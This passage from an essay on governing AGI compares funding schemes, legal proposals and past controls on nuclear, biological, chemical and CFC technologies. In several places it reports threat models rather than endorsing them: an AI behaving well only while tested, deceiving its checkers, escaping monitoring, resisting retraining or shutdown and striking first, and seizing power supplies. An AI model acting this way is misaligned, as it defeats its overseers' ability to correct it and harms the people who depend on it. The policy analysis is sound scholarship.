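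He did not think the government knew enough to tell developers how to reach this goal, because it could not list the requirements for a friendly AI project or describe the finished product. He was doubtful about prizes for the same reason, since they work best when the goal is measurable and an impartial judge can say who has reached it. The Fredkin Prize, for example, offered $100,000 for the first computer to beat the world chess champion, and the makers of IBM's Deep Blue won it in 1997 after a match that anyone could follow. Nobody could write a similar test for friendliness, because a dangerous AI might behave well during the test.

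McGinnis preferred grants on the model of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funds medical research. Scientists would propose their own projects, and panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would choose those that promised to advance AI with suitable safeguards. The panels would not need a general definition of friendly AI, because they would only compare the proposals they received. The program would start small and cheap, and the government could expand it once it had shown results.

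McGinnis expected public funding to bring two benefits besides safer designs. If the funded projects stayed ahead in computing power, their AI could help find defenses against more dangerous AI. It could also help officials judge other new technologies quickly, by warning of real dangers and calming mistaken fears. McGinnis read the Singularity Institute as wanting the government not to intervene, but he thought friendly AI needed public money to beat less friendly kinds.

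The plan is attractive because it forbids nothing and would have cost little to try. But a small program can't stay ahead of large companies in computing power. Deciding whether to expand it would also require a measure of progress toward friendly AI, and he doubted prizes because there was no such measure. The panelists would have come from a field where most people saw no danger in 2010, so they might have favored proposals for impressive AI that included a few paragraphs about safeguards.

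### Venture funding and a government project

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a proposal by Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, for an organization to fund several teams working on safe AGI, much as venture capitalists fund start-ups. It would keep funding the promising teams and cut off any that failed to make significant progress. This would waste less money on dead ends than long grants do. But a team that needs to impress its funder every year would be tempted to work on capability, where progress is easy to demonstrate. Progress in safety may consist of discovering that a popular design can't be made safe.

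Mohit Kaushal and Scott Nolan proposed in 2015 that the government sponsor a project to build AGI that meets set criteria. A government can stop a project it owns more easily than it can stop a company's research. However, McGinnis had argued that the government did not know what the criteria should be. Other countries might also see a single official project as an attempt to win the race to build AGI.

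### Which research makes AI safer?

All three plans assume that money can speed up safety more than danger. In 2002, Bostrom named this strategy "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people against the dangerous ones. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon applied a wider version to AI in 2012, which they called "differential intellectual progress". They wanted scientific, philosophical and technical work on AI safety to outpace work on AI capability, so that people would know how to build a safe superhuman AI before anyone could build an arbitrary one.

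Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that nobody knows which kinds of progress to speed up. Better computer networks, for instance, might make AGI more dangerous by giving it more machines to break into. But if the world already has enough networked machines for an AGI to do great harm, further work on networks might mainly make them harder to attack.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how hard the sorting can be. In 2017 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, published an early version of the method with colleagues there and at DeepMind, including Legg. They wanted to give an AI a goal that nobody could write as a formula. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better clip in each pair. A program learned to predict their choices, and the robot trained to do what the program predicted people would like. The robot could do a backflip after about 900 comparisons.

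This looked like safety research, since it addressed the problem of telling a machine what humans want. OpenAI then applied the method to language models, and in 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same method, and its success drew enormous investment into AI capability.

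Christiano argued in 2023 that the method had probably done more good than harm. He thought companies would soon have found other ways to make language models useful, and that holding the method back would have hidden how capable the models were, making later progress more abrupt. Nobody can check this, because we can't observe what would have happened without the method. Its benefit to safety is also uncertain, because it rewards answers that people like, which are sometimes wrong.

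Research that speeds up both AI safety and AGI can still be worth funding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI is 20 years away and making it safe will take 25. A discovery that saves six years of safety work and brings AGI three years closer cuts the shortfall from five years to two. If it instead saves three years of safety work and brings AGI six years closer, the shortfall grows to eight. Funders can't estimate either figure well, but they can avoid paying for research that companies would willingly fund.

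### Building AGI sooner, and in the open

Goertzel and Pitt thought it safest to start serious work on AGI early. Computers, programming languages and algorithms keep improving, so the same ideas about AGI would lead to slower progress in 2012 than in 2022. Slow progress would let researchers study each stage and correct their designs and their theories of machine ethics. If serious work began later, people who cared little about ethics could rush ahead using brute computing power.

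An early AGI would be easier to contain than the same program released later, when there would be more cheap hardware for it to run on. If the price of computing halves every two years, the money needed to run one AGI today will be enough to run about a thousand in twenty years.

Yudkowsky and others took the opposite view, that working on AGI is dangerous until people have solved the philosophical problems and know which designs are safe. Goertzel and Pitt's argument also assumes that AI research does not affect how fast hardware improves, but early successes can attract money for better hardware. After AlexNet's success in 2012, chip companies began to design processors for AI, and the leading developers have since filled data centers with them. Starting early may still have helped, because researchers could study weak language models before strong ones existed, but it did not keep progress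 slow.

Goertzel and Pitt also wanted the work to be open source, so that anyone could read and reuse the code, as with the Linux operating system. They distrusted self-appointed elites who claimed to know what was best for everyone, even if those elites were saints. Programmers have a saying that with enough people looking, every bug is easy to find, and outside theorists can criticize a design only if they can see it. Secrecy was also unreliable protection, because a rival could take over a secret group's leadership or seize the project by force, or a member could defect with the code.

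They admitted that terrorists could take a public AGI project and turn it into something terribly destructive. They offered the partial reassurance that terrorists already had access to much dangerous knowledge and made little use of it, apparently because people with the skill to turn public research into working systems rarely join such groups. They could not say how strong this protection was. It would also weaken as AI improved, because a capable enough AI would supply much of the skill terrorists lacked.

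Some supporters of open-source AGI, such as Bill Hibbard, also wanted regulation. The Singularity Institute helped found OpenCog but later came to prefer closed development. OpenAI moved in the same direction. It promised in 2015 to share its research widely, but when it released GPT-4 in 2023, it kept the model's size and training methods secret, citing competition and safety. Companies that publish their models' weights follow only part of Goertzel and Pitt's plan. Their models carry the same risk of misuse, but outsiders often can't see the training data or help with the design.

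### Hanson's case for law

Robin Hanson, the economist who doubted Miller's sudden intelligence explosion, thought safety depended more on good law than on robots being weak or having the right values. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he wrote that when he asked his students what kind of robots they would like, most seemed to want weak, stupid ones that were easy to kill. Experts at a workshop that month were more generous, but mostly agreed that robots must have the right values.

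He compared the choice with having to move to another country. A sensible emigrant would ask whether they could earn a living there and whether the law would protect them from robbery and violence, rather than look for a nation of short, sickly people or survey the inhabitants' values. He argued that, as long as robots are not vastly more capable than humans, people should likewise want them to be able, peaceful trading partners. Robots' values would matter much less if they got what they wanted mainly by trading.

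Later, when robots can do everything better than humans, humans would be like people choosing a country to retire in. They would live on what they owned and need robots to respect their property. If AI made the world economy a thousand times larger and humans kept only 1 percent of it, they would still have ten times as much as they have today.

Hanson argued that powerful robots would leave that 1 percent alone because they would need law to keep the peace among themselves. If the same law protected humans, robots that robbed humans would put their own property at risk. This is also why he opposed special laws for machines. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he argued that society should let uploads (human minds copied into computers) live, work, lend and trade through the same institutions as everyone else, and that treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily might be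 unwise. He accepted that a majority could always agree to rob or kill a small group, but noted that people could already do this to retirees.

Hanson also preferred law to Chalmers's ideal of proving that an AI would always have benign values and pass them on to every system it built. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he proposed that older generations pay younger ones, under contract, to preserve specific loyalties. He considered this easier and safer than the strict controls needed even to attempt such a proof, and said it had many successful precedents.

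The roboticist Hans Moravec expected efficient robots to squeeze humans out of existence unless governments taxed the robots to support people. He also wanted laws requiring AGIs to be programmed to be safe and obedient. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, thought that adding law and economics to other safeguards would make the whole plan more robust, but that relying on them alone would be a mistake.

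### Why would a stronger party obey?

Yampolskiy and Fox accepted that law and trade might be enough while AI was near the human level and perhaps had a humanlike mind. They thought Hanson was wrong to extend this to machines far more powerful than people. Such an AI could escape monitoring and resist punishment, as could a person much stronger than the state, and it would need nothing that humans could offer in return for good behavior.

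An AI might instead prove it was trustworthy by showing its source code, which humans can't do with their brains. But Yampolskiy and Fox warned that if the AI's ability to deceive grew faster than people's ability to check, looking trustworthy would do more harm than good.

Their argument is strongest when one AI dominates, but Hanson imagined many AIs that need protection from one another. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a LessWrong post, suggests that law could protect humans in such a world as long as the majority, weighted by power, remains committed to it. That majority could change its mind. If people respect the law today partly out of empathy or conformism, machines without those traits might not respect it.

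AGIs could also ruin people without breaking the law. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggested that they could sell humans addictive products, or lead them through a series of voluntary trades that left them with almost nothing. A second LessWrong post, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are*, pointed out how much humans would give up by settling for trade, comparing the benefits of trading with the world economy to those of living in an economy devoted to pleasing them. That is a good reason to want AI with the right values, but law may be the best protection available if nobody knows how to build such an AI.

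### Contracts for AI

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, have revived the legal approach with a more explicit model in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They argue that present law makes conflict more likely because it treats an AI as its owner's property. Suppose an AI's goals overlap with its company's by 40 percent. The company would rather have an AI with an 80 percent overlap, so it has reason to reprogram the AI or switch it off. The AI can foresee this and has reason to resist, and each side does better by striking first.

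New penalties would not deter an AI that already expects its owner to switch it off. A legal right not to be switched off would not help much either, because humans would lose what the AI gained from it, so the AI would have reason to doubt that they would honor it.

Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations can. Courts could then enforce billions of small contracts between humans and AIs. Humans might supply computing power, for example, and receive a cure for a disease. If either side attacked the other, it would lose all its future deals. A single contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a breach.

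They illustrate the case for peace between humans and an AI with a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side could expect 40 percent of the original total from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that. Humans would be in a much weaker position if the AI had a 99 percent chance of winning and the war destroyed only 1 percent of resources. The AI could then expect about 98 percent by fighting, so without gains from trade, humans could hope to keep only about 2 percent.

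Humans and AI could keep trading even after AI was better than humans at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She is better off paying a slower accountant $300, because her half hour is worth $500. Similarly, an AI that is short of computing power might pay humans to look after its servers and use its own chips for something more valuable. But if it is short of energy, which humans also need to live, it has an incentive to seize the power supply and let them starve.

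Sotala and Yampolskiy had already cited the decline of Britain's working horses as a discouraging precedent. Their number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924, because the wage at which employers would have kept them all did not cover their feed. Similarly, an AI might still gain from trading with people at wages too low for them to live on. Hanson's emphasis on property is therefore important, although many people own very little.

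Salib and Goldstein concede that their plan fails against an AI that can defeat humans with almost no loss to itself or has no use for human labor. If the first AIs considered for rights were that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." They would also deny AIs any right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight, or to keep their abilities private, and would make the other rights conditional on not using wealth to become more dangerous to humans. Checking compliance would require the same monitoring as a ban on secret projects. Even in their best case, each side should attack if it expects the other to, so the law has to give both sides reason to expect that peace will last.

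The proposal is therefore most useful while AIs are dangerous but still have something to lose. This period could last decades in a soft takeoff and hardly exist in a hard one. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 moved the other way, passing laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Existing law holds people and companies responsible for what AI does, and Scherer's proposed liability scheme would have done the same.

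### What people actually funded

Around 2012 AGI safety had very little funding, and nearly all of it came from private donors. Goertzel and Pitt complained that research funders paid little attention to AGI ethics. Sebastian Farquhar of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, later estimated that the whole field spent less than $2 million in 2014. Google bought DeepMind in January of that year for a reported £400 million, several hundred times what the field spent.

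Grants began to arrive in 2015, after Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. Outside experts reviewed nearly 300 applications, and the institute chose 37 projects. This was close to McGinnis's plan, but with private money. These are some of the main grant programs since then:

| Year | Funder | Amount | Public money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | About $7 million | No |
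| 2023 | US National Science Foundation, with the private foundation Open Philanthropy | $10.9 million | Partly |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | About $40 million planned | No |
| 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and partners | £15 million | Partly |

The National Science Foundation's program is the closest match to what McGinnis wanted, but it came thirteen years after his essay, and its first round of grants totaled about as much as the NIH spends in two hours. Britain committed more money, putting £100 million in 2023 into the task force that became its AI Security Institute, which mostly employs its own researchers. The institute's 2025 program offers outside researchers grants of up to £1 million. It also gives them a route to private venture capital, which is a little like Legg's idea.

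Nobody has a reliable total for safety spending, because companies don't publish theirs and much safety work also improves their products. Companies' promises are a poor guide to what they spend. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to controlling superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team responsible ten months later, and Fortune reported that the team never received that share.

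Far more money goes to AI capability than to safety. In early 2026 Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors to expect about $500 billion in combined capital spending that year, much of it on data centers for AI. Even if the world spent $500 million on safety research, those three companies would be spending 1,000 times as much. The comparison is rough, since data centers also serve customers and run safety experiments. The ratio is less extreme for published papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, found that about 2 percent of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety.

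Goertzel and Pitt predicted that once AGI research produced exciting results, more money would go to AGI ethics as well as to AGI. They were right, but funding for capabilities grew far more. McGinnis hoped that publicly funded projects would stay ahead of all other AI. A £1 million grant is too small for that, because training a leading model can cost hundreds of times as much, so grant-funded researchers mostly study models that companies have already built.

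## Comparison with nuclear, biological and other regulated technologies

Around 2012, both optimists and pessimists about regulating AGI appealed to history. Goertzel and Pitt wrote that "one struggles to find good examples" of an advanced economy slowing a technology like AI. They meant a technology that has no precise definition, is used in many industries, soon brings large economic benefits, and seems dangerous only in speculative, long-term ways. Sotala and Yampolskiy were more hopeful. They wrote, without listing examples, that countries had successfully brought many technologies under international rules.

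Both claims can be true. Few technologies besides AI meet all of Goertzel and Pitt's conditions, so a close historical match is unlikely. But past technologies met only some of the conditions, which gives some idea of which ones matter.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Robert Oppenheimer and other advisers to the State Department wrote the original plan, which *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) compares with rival plans. The advisers thought inspections alone would not work, so they proposed an international authority that would own all the world's uranium and run every facility that could help make a bomb. Countries would keep their power stations. The authority would spread its facilities among several countries, so that no country would have them all if the agreement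 collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to a United Nations commission on June 14, 1946. He opened by telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He wanted swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, for any country that broke the rules, and no member of the Security Council would have been able to veto it. The Soviet Union would have had to open its uranium resources to a survey before the United States gave up anything important, so the Americans could have learned Soviet secrets and then withdrawn.

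Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months, punish violators under their own laws, and keep the veto. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it. The world's stock of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

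Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had more than enough problems to make it fail. Trust between the United States and the Soviet Union was already collapsing, and by mid-1946 both were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that even the advisers' gentler version depended on the two countries cooperating. The advisers also wrongly believed they could "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb, but the talks failed before this mattered. Goertzel and Pitt's worry about vague definitions did not apply, because atomic bombs were easy to define and required uranium and huge factories.

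A treaty that froze AI development today would leave American companies ahead, and China might see it much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. MIRI's 2025 draft treaty avoids this mistake by giving both countries a veto, but the veto weakens enforcement.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United Nations dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957, and *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a LessWrong post, describes the agency as much weaker than the authority the Americans had proposed. The IAEA became more important after 1968, when countries began to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons for the time being. The other members promised not to build any and to accept IAEA inspections, and in return they could get help with nuclear energy.

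Negotiations for a treaty on nuclear weapons failed in 1946 but succeeded in 1968. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and reports one explanation for the difference. By 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other, and both gained from keeping nuclear weapons away from other countries. On this view, an AI treaty is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like.

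Nuclear inspectors check a country's nuclear material against the amounts it has declared. They weigh it, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. If the totals do not match, some of the material may have gone into a weapon. This method works well at a power station, where inspectors can count the fuel rods, but less well at a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, could go missing without anyone noticing.

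Governments accept these inspections partly because nuclear plants are separate from most of the economy. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would spy on their nuclear industry, but did not expect the inspectors to learn much about the rest of the country's defenses. An inspector with full access to an AI data center might see military plans, customers' private data and trade secrets from many industries. American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed in the 1970s and 1980s partly because effective inspections would also have exposed other military secrets. A spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one, and inspectors would have had to look closely to tell the difference.

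Several countries built nuclear weapons despite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it, and India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. North Korea joined, and in 1992 inspectors found that its plutonium did not match its declaration, but this did not stop it from withdrawing in 2003 and testing a bomb in 2006. Iraq passed inspections at its declared sites while it ran a secret program elsewhere, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then wrote a stronger agreement that lets inspectors look beyond declared sites, but each country decides whether to accept it.

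Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped keep the number down, although the cost of a bomb and protection by nuclear-armed allies also discouraged countries from building one. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991.

Limiting nuclear weapons to nine countries is a fairly good result, but the same result would be terrible for AGI, because a single violator might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can strike back after any attack, but nobody can see a similar point at which more AI stops being useful. Governments therefore have less reason to settle for the AI they already have.

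Nuclear tests are also easy to detect. Seismometers around the world picked up North Korea's 2006 test, although it was weaker than a thousand tons of TNT. An AI training run produces no such signal. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, objects more broadly that nuclear energy is a well-defined set of techniques that need particular materials, while "AI" covers a huge range of uses. It also finds no political will to create anything as elaborate as an IAEA for AI.

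### Could a test ignite the atmosphere?

The Manhattan Project's worry about igniting the atmosphere began in 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. The heat from each fusion could set off the nitrogen around it until the whole atmosphere burned. Hans Bethe and others calculated that hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it, so the reaction would die out.

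The formal report came in August 1946, a year after the first test. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller made generous assumptions about how easily nitrogen fuses and still found that the energy losses were always larger than the gains. However, they recommended more work because the argument was complex and they had little experimental data to check it. Shulman and Armstrong point out that a report written after the test would have protected nobody if the earlier calculation had been wrong.

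Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, reportedly said in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe rejected that account and said the project's calculations had ruled ignition out. Even if Compton remembered correctly, a few scientists chose the limit in secret for everyone on Earth.

Physicists of the same generation got a similar calculation badly wrong in 1954. The designers of a US hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll expected an explosion of about 6 megatons. They had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and the bomb released 15 megatons and spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands. The scientists who ruled out igniting the atmosphere deserve credit for checking, but they could have overlooked something too. AI developers are in a worse position because they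 have no theory that would let them do such a calculation.

### Nuclear power

Goertzel and Pitt allowed one exception to their claim, nuclear power, where governments had slowed research. They thought this research was easier to slow than AI research because the economic benefit was fairly modest, only one industry was involved, everyone knew exactly what the rules covered, and the risks were immediate.

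A regulator can easily tell whether a building is a nuclear reactor, and the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 frightened people who had never thought about speculative risks. American regulators approved no new power reactors between 1978 and 2012, and Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023. But nuclear power can have large benefits. France gets around two-thirds of its electricity from it.

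Goertzel and Pitt did not mention that coal, gas and now solar power can replace nuclear power, so Germany could close its reactors and still have electricity. The effect of regulation is also hard to separate from that of high building costs and cheap gas. Slowing a technology can also do harm, because countries with fewer reactors often burned more coal, and the air pollution from coal kills people every year.

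### Asilomar and the ban on biological weapons

Biologists learned to join DNA from different species in the early 1970s. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues to stop two kinds of experiment, because they feared these might create bacteria that would resist antibiotics or cause cancer. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, and some also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

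The National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines applied only to research the agency funded, but Cambridge, Massachusetts, extended them to private laboratories in 1977. Regulators relaxed the rules over the following years as experiments went ahead without causing the feared harm. By 1982 people with diabetes could buy insulin made by modified bacteria.

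This is an example of researchers slowing their work because of a speculative risk. They acted early, when few laboratories could do the experiments and no industry depended on them. They could also easily use weakened bacteria instead for much of the work.

The organizers at Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing or stockpiling these weapons, came into force a month later. The treaty has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

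The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons program. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Tens of thousands of people worked on the program, and some used new genetic techniques to make diseases harder to treat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia's government did not admit the truth until 1992.

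Inspections might not have caught this. The tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, so the treaty bans biological materials based on their purpose, which inspectors can't see. In 2001 the United States rejected an inspection plan, saying inspections would miss cheating and expose business and defense secrets. A law banning work intended to produce AGI would also depend on a purpose that inspectors can't see. James Hughes, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, considered biological weapons a bad precedent for giving up AGI, because no country gave up vaccines or other peaceful biology along with the weapons.

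### Withholding dangerous results: bird flu and cryptography

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections. That year Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each produced a form of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Kawaoka's was a hybrid of H5N1 and a human flu virus. Both scientists had American government funding.

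In December 2011 a US advisory board recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Thirty-nine flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments in January. The board reconsidered in March, after Kawaoka and Fouchier revised their papers and explained more about the risks and benefits. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both appeared by June 2012.

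The board could only advise, but the Dutch government had more power and made Fouchier apply for an export license before sending the paper to an American journal. The pause, planned for 60 days, lasted about a year. The US government stopped funding some similar experiments from 2014 to 2017, and in 2025 it ordered another halt. The researchers lost time and money, but the details of the 2011 experiments have remained public.

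A similar dispute over AI began in December 2026. The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the agency wanted only small, defined teams to continue, coordinating closely with it. A senior British cybersecurity official confirmed a new and valid discovery but saw no immediate danger.

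OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) replied in a joint statement on December 5. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government, and they supported its call for everyone to move to newer methods that the weaknesses do not affect. They planned to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years early.

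Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause after finding weaknesses in cryptography, but they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) quotes their argument that slowing legitimate research "will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". In 2010, McGinnis made much the same argument against banning AI research.

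That argument is stronger for cryptography than for flu. Once people know that a code is weak they can replace it, so an early warning helps the defenders. People can't remove their vulnerability to flu that way, and a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. But the companies' experience suggests that secrecy won't last. If two laboratories found weaknesses separately within months, a third may do so soon.

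The companies have in effect followed the flu board's first advice, to announce the conclusion and withhold the method. Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained how Claude had found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a simplified version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing the details was much safer.

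The main difference between the two disputes is that OpenAI and Anthropic could refuse, because they do not need the NSA's money to continue. The flu researchers depended on government grants, as do most of the scientists whom medical review boards oversee. If the NSA was only making a request, as it appears, the companies could accept just the parts they agreed with.

### Chemical weapons and the ozone layer

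The Chemical Weapons Convention has been much more successful than the Biological Weapons Convention. A 1925 agreement had banned the use of poison gas in war but let countries keep stockpiles. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, bans the weapons themselves and has its own inspectors. It sorts dangerous chemicals into three groups, with the tightest limits on those that have almost no peaceful use, such as sarin. A factory may produce large amounts of a chemical such as phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War but is now used to make plastics, as long as it reports the amounts and accepts inspections.

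Chemical companies helped to design the inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention and made sure that the rules let them protect trade secrets. By July 2023, members had destroyed all of the more than 72,000 metric tons of chemical weapons they had declared. Some countries still cheated. Syria, for example, joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus but kept using chemical weapons. Its violations were far smaller in scale than the stockpiles other countries gave up. It also helped that armies lost little by giving up gas, because they found it unreliable and had better weapons.

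The closest counterexample to Goertzel and Pitt's claim is the control of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), profitable gases that many industries used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, when the danger was still largely theoretical and seven years before scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. CFCs met all of Goertzel and Pitt's conditions except being hard to define, because a chemist can say exactly what a CFC is.

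Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It first required developed countries to cut their use of the main CFCs by half, and later meetings turned this into a complete phaseout. Several features made it work:

- A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could sell substitutes instead.
- Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.
- Poorer countries had more time, and richer ones paid many of their costs.
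- Scientists could measure the gases in the air, so cheating left evidence.

Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol. Countries have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040. When factories in eastern China apparently resumed making one CFC after 2012, monitoring stations detected the extra gas, and emissions soon fell again.

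Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed CFCs while considering the writer Bill McKibben's examples of relinquishment, which included DDT, genetically modified crops, China's retreat from seafaring in the 1400s and Japan's from firearms in the 1600s. They replied that DDT and CFCs had reasonable alternatives, which AGI probably does not. The other relinquishments were reversed or only partial, since China now has a navy, Japan fought in the Second World War, and American farmers widely grow modified crops. Europe's restrictions on these crops are still a partial answer to Goertzel and Pitt, because governments there have prevented nearly all of them from being grown over risks that remain mostly speculative. But Europe already had plenty of food, so it gave up less by rejecting the crops than it would by rejecting AI.

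### Scoring the cases

The table scores each case as of the time people tried to control the technology. A substitute is anything else that could do most of the same job. For many countries in 1968, that included protection by a nuclear-armed ally. Many of these scores are judgment calls.

| Case | Clear definition? | Detectable inputs? | Number of actors | Civilian value | Visible harm? | Substitutes? | Result |
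|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes | Yes | Few | Uncertain | Yes | No | Failed |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Yes | Yes | Dozens of countries | Medium | Yes | Partly | Mostly worked |
| Nuclear power, since the 1970s | Yes | Yes | Few | Medium | Yes | Yes | Slowed in some countries |
| Joining DNA, 1975 | Yes | Partly | Few laboratories | Low at first | No | Yes | Worked for a short time |
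| Biological weapons, 1975 | No | No | Few programs, many laboratories | High | Little | Yes | Massive violation |
| Bird flu papers, 2012 | Partly | No | Dozens of laboratories | Medium | No | Partly | Pause, then full publication |
| Cryptography request, 2026 | Partly | Partly | Two asked, more able | High | No | No | No pause announced |
| Chemical weapons, 1997 | Mostly | Mostly | Many companies | High | Yes | Yes | Mostly worked |
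| CFCs, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Few main producers | High | Partly | Yes | Worked |
| AI, 2012 | No | No | Many | High | No | No | No limits |
| AI, 2026 | Partly | For the largest models | Few leaders, many followers | Very high | Some | Partly | Reporting rules, no global limit |

Success was most closely associated with clear definitions and substitutes, since every successful attempt had at least a mostly clear definition and at least a partial substitute. Detectable inputs were almost as closely associated, although Asilomar relied mostly on the scientists' own cooperation. No failed attempt had all three. CFCs and industrial chemicals were regulated successfully despite their high civilian value. Visible harm helped in several cases, but the Baruch Plan failed even after Hiroshima, and biologists acted in 1974 before anyone had been hurt. Having few actors did not guarantee success either,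 since the Baruch Plan failed although only two countries really mattered in 1946.

Since 2012, AI has in some ways become more like the technologies that were regulated successfully. Regulators can measure training compute, and governments can track and restrict the hardware that the most capable models need. Superintelligence also has a partial substitute that Sotala and Yampolskiy did not consider in their reply to McKibben. A country that gave up superintelligence could keep using today's models and narrower systems to design drugs or write software. But companies expect much more from the next models than from the current ones, and most would not consider the substitute equal.

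### How much can nine cases prove?

The nine past attempts support only a weak conclusion. Six features with two possible scores each give 64 combinations, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them. Another person might also score the cases differently. Someone might count the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a failure because four more countries now have nuclear weapons. The treaty would then be a case that failed despite a clear definition, detectable inputs and partial substitutes. The scores were also chosen after the results were known, which makes it easy to find a pattern that fits.

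The cases are not independent either, because the United States and the Soviet Union dominated most of them and diplomats copied ideas from one treaty to the next. Famous cases are also a biased sample, since people rarely write about technologies that nobody tried to control. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch Plan as a single observation, whose outcome a few different decisions might have changed. They recommend studying how officials thought and negotiated instead of relying on the outcome.

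Comparing similar cases is more informative than adding up scores. Nuclear weapons were much the same kind of technology in 1946 and 1968, but the interests of the great powers had changed, so the features in the table can't fully explain why the Baruch Plan failed and the Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly worked. The chemical and biological weapons treaties had many of the same members, and the chemical treaty, which had inspectors, did better. However, chemical weapons were also easier to inspect, and the Cold War had ended by the time that treaty began.

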